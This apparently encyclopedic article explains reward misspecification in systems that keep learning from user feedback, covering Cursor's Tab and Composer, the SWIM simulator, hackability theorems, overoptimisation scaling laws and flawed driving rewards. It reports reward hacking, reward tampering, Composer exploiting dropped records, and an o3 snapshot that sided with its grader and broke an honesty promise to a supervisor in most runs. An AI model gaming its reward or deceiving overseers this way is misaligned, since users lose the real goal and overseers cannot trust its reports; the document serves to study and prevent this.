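# Reward misspecification in deployed systems that learn from runtime feedback

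## How a running system turns events into a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) based on what follows, and adjusts itself to get more reward. This training usually happens before release, in a simulator or test environment, but some systems keep learning in live use. For example, a website that manages its own server capacity can do this, as can a code editor that suggests a programmer's next change. This is called online reinforcement learning. A runtime feedback signal is anything the system measures while running and converts into reward, such as response times, clicks or ratings.

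The people who build such a system have an intended goal, such as satisfied visitors or productive programmers. They cannot measure that goal directly, so they pick a number to stand in for it. This number is the proxy reward, and it is the only thing the learner's training increases. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives two everyday examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing automated tests stands in for working code. A gap between the proxy reward and the intended goal is a reward misspecification, and it can let a learner's scores keep improving without the goal being met.

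### The learning loop

At each step, the learner, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action, then receives a reward and observes the new state. The rule that picks an action in each state is the policy, often a neural network, and the agent adjusts it in response to each reward. The agent aims to maximise its expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. This total is written r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Many methods estimate the total future reward to expect from taking a given action in a given state, called the action value. The policy then mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.

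The reward grades only the action taken. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) treats this as a main difference from supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the correct answer for every example. An agent that receives a reward of 5 cannot tell from it that another action would have earned 7. To find out, it has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that it does not currently rate best.

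*Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) makes the standard distinction between offline learning, which uses a fixed dataset produced by an earlier policy, and online learning, in which the learner gathers its own samples by interacting with an environment. By this definition, an agent practising in a simulator is also learning online. Engineers of self-adaptive systems, meaning software that changes its own structure or behaviour while running, use the term more narrowly. In *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems*, Feit, Metzger and Pohl (2022) describe online learning as happening during operation, with actions that affect the live system and rewards that come from real monitoring data.

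### Why engineers let a system learn on its users

Systems usually learn at runtime because nobody can work out the right behaviour in advance. Feit and colleagues point out that developers may know that switching on more features will slow a system down without knowing by how much. *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Quinton and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a web application that has to answer within 500 milliseconds. A developer writes a rule that turns off the search feature whenever more than 1,000 people are using the site. The rule is a guess, because turning off search may not free enough capacity, and the developer finds out only when traffic reaches that level. A learning system would try other combinations of features until one met the target. In the paper's example, this takes six attempts when the combinations are chosen at random.

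Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had a different reason for learning from real use. It trains its coding agent, Composer, mainly in simulated programming environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues found that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent, and that any model of that person introduces errors. Training on real sessions removes that source of error.

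The drawback is that the experiments affect real people. An exploratory action might switch on every optional feature at once, which Metzger and colleagues note would give visitors a slow site, whereas the same mistake in a simulator would only waste some computing time. Having many possible actions makes this worse. Ten on/off features give 1,024 combinations, and a learner that picks among them at random may run poor ones for a long time. Traffic also changes during the search, and developers add and remove features, so some of what the system has learned may concern actions that no longer exist.

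A simulator can run one task many times and compare the attempts, but in live use, users will not grade several attempts at the same job. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, found that this creates an exploration bottleneck, because better ways of doing the task may stay undiscovered when only one attempt is graded. They run extra attempts from a saved snapshot of the task and have the model grade them, with the user's one judgement as an anchor. The extra attempts help only if their benefit outweighs the errors in the model's grading.

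Learning at runtime still leaves developers with guesswork. They no longer have to specify what the system should do in each situation, but they still have to define what counts as a good result. *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) identifies that step as a source of human error, since a reward often has to balance several conflicting aims.

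### SWIM, a simulated website

Much of the research on self-adaptive systems uses a stand-in for a real site. Moreno, Schmerl and Garlan built *SWIM*, a simulated web application, because experiments on real servers are expensive, slow and impossible to reproduce exactly. On a laptop, it can simulate a 60-server cluster handling 18 hours of traffic, about 29 million requests, in five minutes.

A learner attached to SWIM receives the rate of incoming requests, the throughput and the average response time. It can add or remove servers, and it can adjust a "dimmer", which sets the share of requests that get optional content such as product recommendations. Optional content brings in revenue but takes computing power, and servers cost money. Feit and colleagues reward their agent with a weighted sum of three terms, for user satisfaction, revenue and low cost.

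Suppose traffic jumps. Extra servers keep pages fast and recommendations on, but cost more. Turning the dimmer down keeps pages fast and costs low, but loses revenue. If the agent does nothing, visitors wait. No response achieves all three aims, so the weights in the reward determine which response the agent learns. SWIM also has no real visitors and calculates "user satisfaction" from average response time. Experiments on it can show what a learner does with a given reward, but not whether the reward matches what real visitors want.

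### From event to update

Cursor's Tab feature shows how a live product turns a user's action into a change in the policy. Tab predicts the programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Developers first add code to the product to detect the events of interest, which already requires them to judge what an event means. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar experiment with Continue, an open-source coding assistant. The modified plugin reports a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user makes some other edit or lets ten seconds pass. It therefore reports a rejection even if the user is still reading a long suggestion when the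 ten seconds run out.

The system then logs the event together with the situation and the action that led to it. The learner needs this link to reinforce the right behaviour. Next, the data pipeline drops records that engineers consider broken or irrelevant. A dropped record carries neither reward nor penalty, and Composer came to exploit this.

The system must then convert the remaining events into a number. Jackson and colleagues explain Tab's reward with a simplified version that gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance therefore earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 percent chance loses 0.15. The best policy shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above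 25 percent. A team that wanted a 40 percent threshold would use 0.6 and −0.4 instead. The designers have to decide how much interruption a useful suggestion is worth when they set the threshold, because it can't be read from the logs.

Most systems then add several reward terms into a single total. Tab's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code. The training algorithm uses the total to update the policy. Tab uses a policy gradient method, which lets the policy vary its choices at random, then makes well-rewarded choices more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely.

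Deployment completes the loop and is also part of the learning, because the policy gradient calculation is valid only for actions sampled from the policy it is improving. After an update, the old records describe a previous version's behaviour, so Cursor has to release the new version to users to get usable data. One round of release and collection took 1.5 to 2 hours when the Tab team described it. For Composer, Jackson and colleagues report a cycle of about five hours, including running test suites before each release.

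The resulting Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28 percent higher. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) suggests that, for the same amount of traffic, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before while seeing fewer. This is a clear gain if people mostly accept suggestions that are good for their code, which the accept rate does not measure.

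### Four kinds of signal

The runtime signals that feed these rewards differ in how much of the intended goal they capture and how soon they arrive.

System metrics, such as SWIM's response time, are fast and easy to collect, and they are precise. But they measure the machine's condition, so someone has to assume how that relates to the user's.

User behaviour is nearly as plentiful and comes from the people the system is for. It includes presses of the Tab key and what people type next. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats a follow-up message to a chatbot as evidence about the previous answer, since the message may show that the answer was wrong or ignored an instruction. The training method compares the model's original answer with what the model would have done had it seen the user's reply. The user was not trying to grade anything, so the meaning of the signal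 depends on the conversation around it.

Explicit ratings, such as a thumbs-up, are deliberate grades, but it is hard to get users to give them. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026) reports a study with eBay that reviewed the feedback tools in current AI products and found many hard to discover, unclearly worded and designed with little regard for what users gain by responding. Ratings therefore come only from users who notice the button and think it worth pressing, and these users may not resemble the rest.

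Later outcomes tend to reflect the goal most closely. Cursor, for instance, checks whether Composer's edits are still in the codebase some time after the user accepted them. Keeping an edit is better evidence that it was useful than quickly clicking to accept it, but this evidence arrives later, and by then many other things may have affected whether the edit is still there.

### Misspecification, gaming and tampering

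OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example of a proxy going wrong. An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game in which most people would take the goal to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but none for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race, so they trained the agent on it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

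The reward in this story was misspecified before training started, because it gave points for targets and none for progress. With a less capable learner, the flaw might never have mattered. The circling is specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the proxy reward through such a gap while failing the intended goal. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 examples in *Specification gaming* and stress that the learning algorithm is not at fault in them, because it did what it was built to do but was given the wrong objective. The gap can also lie outside the reward formula. One simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because its designers had made a wrong assumption about the simulator's physics.

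This kind of gaming has persisted as models have improved. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results for current models across 25 scenarios. Rates of reward hacking ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Because the tests used finished models, they show how readily models exploit a loophole but not how often loopholes occur in a system that learns from its users.

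In reward tampering, the learner alters the process that measures or computes the reward. The boat agent did not do this, since the game counted every target correctly. It would have been tampering if the agent had found a way to overwrite the score in the computer's memory. Awarding points for progress round the course might have fixed the boat race, but improving the reward formula does not help once the learner controls its output.

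The line is harder to draw in live systems because the measuring process includes people. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a navigation system whose reward is user satisfaction. It can earn that reward by giving good directions, or by nudging drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach, which changes the preferences the reward was meant to measure. Both strategies produce satisfied users, so logs that record only satisfaction would look the same for either.

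## Why a reward that tracks the goal stops tracking it under optimisation

Designers usually choose a proxy because it has correlated with the goal so far. For example, a website's logs may show that visitors were happier when pages loaded faster. But those logs only cover policies the site has already run, and the correlation may not hold once learning changes the policy.

For example, a site might choose among three policies, A, B and C. A policy's proxy return is the total reward it earns under the proxy, and its true return is the total it would earn if designers could score the intended goal directly.

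| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 3 |

If the site has only run A and B, the proxy and the goal are perfectly correlated in its logs, which contain no information about C. A learner that maximises the proxy will settle on C once it discovers C through exploration, and the true return will fall from 2 to 0. The correlation across all three policies is −0.5, but nobody can calculate that without running C.

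A little experience of C doesn't help much. If C handled 1 percent of requests and A and B shared the rest equally, the correlation would still be 0.83.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare two reward functions over a given set of policies. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

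J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the returns under the two rewards. If J₁ is the proxy return and J₂ the true return, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one, as the switch from B to C does. If no two policies are related in this way, the pair of rewards is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Skalse and colleagues' definition deliberately makes no assumption about how the learner searches, because reinforcement learning is unpredictable. Training often settles on a mediocre policy, and a better algorithm may then jump to very different behaviour.

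Skalse and colleagues proved that when the learner can use any stochastic policy, meaning one that picks its actions with certain probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward is constant or both rank all policies identically. The same holds for any smaller set of policies that includes an open region, where the learner can nudge every action probability slightly up or down. Neither exception is of practical interest. A constant reward is unhackable because no policy can raise it, but it gives the learner no guidance. A designer who could write a proxy that ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward would already have captured the goal.

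The proof uses visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's return is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the matching reward, so it is a linear function of the counts. Suppose the proxy reward is 1 each time the policy does x, and the true reward is 1 each time it does x or y. A change that adds one x and removes two y's raises the proxy return by 1 and lowers the true return by 1. Whenever two non-constant rewards rank policies differently, some change in visit counts raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, and a learner that can shift its counts in any direction can make a small change of this kind.

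When there are finitely many policies to choose from, there may be no change of policy that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, which makes eight policies. Its owner values all the rooms equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom equally but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because cleaning one more rewarded room always makes up for skipping the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

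The safe proxy stops being safe if the robot can also clean a room with some probability. Suppose it switches from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic half the time. The proxy return rises from 0 to 0.5, and the true return falls from 1 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any finite list of policies, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and the designers may have picked a different one.

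The harsher result applies to learners that adjust probabilities, as Cursor's Tab does. It still applies if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that almost always take one action and occasionally explore, because each of these sets contains an open region.

A hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to hacking. The definition counts a proxy and a true reward as a hackable pair even if the loss is tiny or the learner would never come across the policies on which they disagree. It also counts harmless disagreements. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable simply because it gives no credit for solving climate change, which the robot could not do while learning to wash dishes anyway. Only experiments can show how often learners find the harmful policies.

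### What happens as learners become more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments, then scored them on a true reward that they did not use in training. In the traffic simulation, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID simulation, it tightens or relaxes social distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river. In the glucose simulation, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes.

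The proxies have three types of flaw. Misweighting means giving the right aims the wrong weights. An ontological error means using a different measure for the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A scope error means measuring over too small an area, such as the road near one junction.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Type | True return fell | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
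| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalty for harm to health too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | No political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
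| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Extra penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces the patient's costs | Ontological | Yes | No |

In their main experiments, Pan and colleagues varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks generally earned a higher proxy return, but for five of the nine proxies they earned a lower true return. In four of those five cases, the true return dropped suddenly because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour beyond a certain network size. They call this a phase transition.

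The clearest case is a highway that cars join from a ramp, with average speed as the proxy for short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge the self-driving cars with little disruption, but larger networks stopped those cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars on the highway, which were far more numerous, no longer had to slow down for them. The people on the ramp stayed stuck, however, and the average commute got longer. This would have been hard to predict from the smaller networks' behaviour.

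In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of strain. This kept intensive care use and average restrictions low, but it did political damage that the proxy did not measure.

The glucose result depends more on whose goal counts. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin, but the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they had defined the goal as the expected cost to a patient with little money. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later used the same simulator with health as the goal and the price of insulin in the proxy.

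Pan and colleagues also varied aspects of capability other than network size. In Riverraid, they varied the training time for the proxy with too little weight on smooth movement. With longer training, the true return first rose along with the proxy return and then fell, although this proxy had looked harmless when they varied network size. In traffic, they let the agent choose its acceleration more finely, which lowered the true return and left the proxy return roughly the same. In the COVID simulation, they gave the agent a more accurate picture of infections by testing more of the population. The true return fell slightly, with no clear effect on the proxy return. Better sensors or longer training could therefore make a live system's results worse if its reward is misspecified.

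Pan and colleagues also asked whether these proxies were simply bad. They measured the correlation between proxy and true return over 30 runs, once with an agent less than 1 percent of the way through training and once with the trained agent that scored highest on the proxy. Most of the correlations were clearly positive, even where the true return had fallen. Only the average-speed proxy on the merging highway had a negative correlation. Each correlation was measured across runs of a single policy, so it cannot be used to tell whether that policy is better than another.

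Four of the nine proxies did no harm as networks grew. The researchers designed all nine themselves, so the results do not show how common harmful proxies are in practice. The sudden drops are the most worrying finding for anyone running a live system, and the researchers proposed an anomaly detection task to catch them.

### Overoptimisation curves

When the reward comes from human judgement, designers often train a reward model to predict people's preferences, and the learner then optimises that model's score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this optimisation goes wrong. Because human labels are expensive, the study used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, optimised language models against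 those proxies, and tracked the gold model's scores for the resulting answers.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. The curve depends on how far the language model has moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues measured this distance, d, as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how differently two policies distribute their outputs. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score R followed these formulas:

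- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)
- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

The constant α reflects the initial benefit of optimising, and β reflects how quickly the benefit wears off. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, halfway to the point where the gain falls to zero. For reinforcement learning, it peaks about 37 percent of the way to its own zero point. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

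They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy model's training data. If the longer answer was always better in that data, the proxy model may learn to reward length, and its score will keep rising after extra length stops improving the answers. Larger proxy models and more data reduced the problem.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not make overoptimisation worse. Their language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold score at almost the same distance from the initial policy. They compared only these two sizes, however, and their result contrasts with that of Pan and colleagues, whose earlier experiments covered at least a hundredfold range of sizes.

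*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Leaving out the reward model therefore does not prevent overoptimisation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a learner can usefully optimise with a given amount of data. The achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the limit on KL divergence. Their theory treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The best of n draws improves only with the square root of log n, and comparisons can only help the learner choose among answers they cover. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation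 brings no gain and risks overoptimisation. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

By this formula, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would double the useful KL limit but increase the gain by only about 41 percent. A busy product can log 100 million events in a day, but M counts comparisons that reflect the true reward apart from random noise. Clicks and accepted edits may differ systematically from the true reward, and collecting more of them only gives a more precise estimate of what people click on or accept.

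Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback can help, but it cannot close a gap between the feedback and the goal. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the optimisation into k rounds and retraining the reward model for each would add βd log k to the final gold score, because each new reward model learns from the current policy's answers. They list the gap between feedback and goal as the main limitation of their study, since their gold model is correct by definition.

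### Models that follow the grader

A language model can also learn what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its output, and aim for that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking and present a way to measure it. While the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model acts just like one that follows its developers' intentions.

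Researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers then give both copies the same tasks. The more each copy's code follows its grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model is.

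The documents have to describe two parties with opposing preferences, because when early trials described only one party's preference, models often inferred that other parties shared it. The team avoided simply stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

The first experiments used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The team tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law grew as training went on. Behaviour changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

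The team then tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it can't finish the job without it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership demanded that the task be finished by any means. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

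| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot kept its promise 91 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. An evaluator who saw only those runs would have judged it far more honest than the early snapshot.

The team tested the method on models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit their rewards. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. In a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues note that this matches Redwood's view of how strongly each model had learned to exploit its rewards. The method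 did less well on a model that the team had trained to please users. The model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, possibly because the training had not fully worked.

These results come from unreleased snapshots, mostly on coding tasks. A simple controller like the one attached to SWIM has no internal representation of a grader to follow. The risk is more relevant to products like Composer, where a language model keeps training on its users' reactions.

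### When a correlated proxy is safe to optimise

Optimising an imperfect proxy often does no harm. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, using randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards in small artificial environments, such as grids. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 19.3 percent of their experiments, the true return rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased.

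One explanation is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, and the possible points form a solid with flat faces. Optimisation moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, this raises the true return too at first. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it has to change direction and move along that face, which may lower the true return. The smaller the angle between the two rewards, the less likely the true return is to fall.

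This leads to a rule for when to stop if the designers know that the angle is at most θ. At each step, they divide the gain in proxy return by the distance the visit counts have moved. They stop once this ratio falls below sin θ times the size of the proxy reward, because from then on at least one possible true reward within the angle θ could get worse. In the experiments, the rule prevented the fall every time. Because it is designed for the worst case, it also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designers underestimate θ, the result can be as bad as with no rule at all.

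Laidlaw and colleagues take a different approach, based on staying close to known behaviour. They begin with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations that this policy produces. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy earns. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out, this is less strict than the definition of Skalse and colleagues. Laidlaw and colleagues then proved a lower bound on the change in true return:

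true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the base policy's. A stronger correlation allows a larger departure.

The formula gives sensible results for the three-policy site when C handles 1 percent of requests and A and B share the rest. Sending every request to B raises the proxy return by 0.93 standard deviations, and the square-root term is 0.56. With r at 0.83, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.45 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 0.99. Sending every request to C raises the proxy return by 2.86 standard deviations, but the square-root term is 5.48 because C was so rare before. The bound is negative, so the formula doesn't guarantee a gain, and the true return falls. If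 the site had never used C, the theorem would not cover a move to C.

In practice, the method subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy departs from the base policy. In the traffic simulation, the base policy earned a true return of −2,280. Optimising average speed without a penalty lowered this to −57,380, while optimising it with the best version of the penalty raised the return to −1,150. Training directly on the true reward gave −930.

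The penalty has to cover the situations a policy leads to as well as its individual actions. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step acts much like the base policy, yet the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. Penalties on actions alone did not improve true return there.

Both methods need information about the true reward, which designers lack. Karwowski and colleagues' method needs a limit on the angle, and Laidlaw and colleagues' method needs the correlation r. The published results for the penalty also use whichever penalty strength gave the best true return. A team could estimate these quantities by measuring the goal directly on a sample, for example through expert judgement, but the estimates would be only as good as those measurements.

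### The prediction for runtime signals

For systems that learn from their users, these findings imply that a correlation between proxy and true reward under the current policy is weak evidence that it will hold under a later one. The closest experiments, by Laidlaw and colleagues, support this. In all five cases they examined, including traffic control and a language model trained with a reward model, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without a penalty left the true return below the base policy's. They chose these cases as examples of reward hacking, so the results show that a good correlation can fail but not how often it does. Among deployed systems, Pan and colleagues cite YouTube, where optimising recommendations for watch time harmed user satisfaction.

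The old logs become weaker evidence as the policy moves further from the one that produced them. After one small update, they still cover most of the system's behaviour. But Cursor's Tab team could release a new version about every two hours, and many small updates can add up to a large change. Limiting how much each version differs from the last does not prevent this. The guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues holds only for distance from a fixed base policy under which someone has measured the correlation.

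The failure doesn't show in the runtime signal, because the proxy return keeps rising while the true return falls. In the highway-merging example, a display of average speed would have shown steady improvement. Tab's accept rate could likewise rise while the code gets worse, so someone would have to recheck the code itself under the new policy.

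## Errors in choosing and weighting the parts of a reward

Designers introduce many of the gaps that optimisation exploits while writing the reward. They usually list their aims, choose a measurement for each one, and take a weighted sum of the measurements. A mistake at any step is hard to see in the finished formula, so designers mostly judge a reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does.

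### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals. They picked ten for close study and wrote to the authors to fill in missing details. They then applied eight checks, most of which need only the reward formula and some arithmetic. Six of them gave these results:

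| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include hints about how to drive? | Yes in 13 of 19, arguably in 2 more |
| Does a drive that ends in a crash score above staying parked? | Yes in 7 of 9 |
| Does the reward demand safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old? | No in 9 of 9 |
| Do trained agents exploit a loophole? | No blatant cases, one mild one |
| Did designers tune the reward by trial and error? | Yes in all 8 cases where they described their process |
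| Does the publication fully describe the learning problem? | Yes in 1 of 10 |

The other two checks are for outcomes that the reward omits, such as passengers' comfort, and outcomes that it counts twice. For example, a reward with separate penalties for collisions and repair costs penalizes a dented bumper twice.

For the parked-car check, Knox and colleagues compared two imaginary drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards gave the drive that crashed a higher total. In those seven, the points for driving, or the penalty for standing still, outweighed the penalty for crashing.

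The remaining two rewards failed the next check, which finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. Suppose a reward gives 100 for a completed trip, −50 for a trip that ends in a crash and 0 for staying parked. This ranks the outcomes sensibly, but a car that crashes on two trips out of three averages (100 − 50 − 50)/3 = 0, the same as a parked car, so a car that crashes even slightly less often earns more by driving. For driving to break even at one crash per 100,000 completed trips, the designer would have to set the crash at −10 million, a number few people would choose by intuition.

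Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would allow a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate drunk teenagers do. The comparison is rough, and one of the nine came from a racing game, where road safety standards don't apply. Lenient penalties can also be defended, because a heavy penalty may teach an agent that drives badly early in training never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a reasonably good policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

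### Hints that change the best policy

A drive gives most of its useful feedback at the end, when the car has either arrived or not. Designers are therefore tempted to add rewards along the way for behaviour that usually helps, which researchers call reward shaping. The driving publications rewarded cars for keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight and not changing lanes. Each of these rewards encourages the wrong behaviour in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the closely studied publications used shaping, and none of them separated the shaping rewards from the true reward.

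A reward meant only as a hint can end up determining what an agent learns. In an early example from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simple example. A bicycle moves along a row of positions, with a reward of −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, so a step forward now earns 2 and a step back still earns −1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1 in total, and the bicycle can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

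The solution is to charge for steps in the wrong direction. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says roughly how promising that state is. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If the potential rises by 3 with each position and γ is 1, a step forward earns an extra 3 and a step back loses an extra 3. Going forward and back now costs 2, as it did before shaping. Any route that returns to its starting point gains nothing from the hints.

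Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this form never changes which policies are best. It lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. They also proved that any other added reward may make a worse policy come out best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Rescaling the whole reward by a positive number is also harmless. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, describe potential shaping as safe under arbitrary transition dynamics, meaning however the environment responds to actions. This is valuable for a system that learns at runtime because its developers could not predict those responses.

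The guarantee applies to the designer's original reward, including any mistakes in it. The practical benefit may also be smaller than designers hope. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that on a humanoid robot, potential-based terms sped up learning only slightly, but they were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them, which helps when the right weight is uncertain.

### Tuning by trial and error

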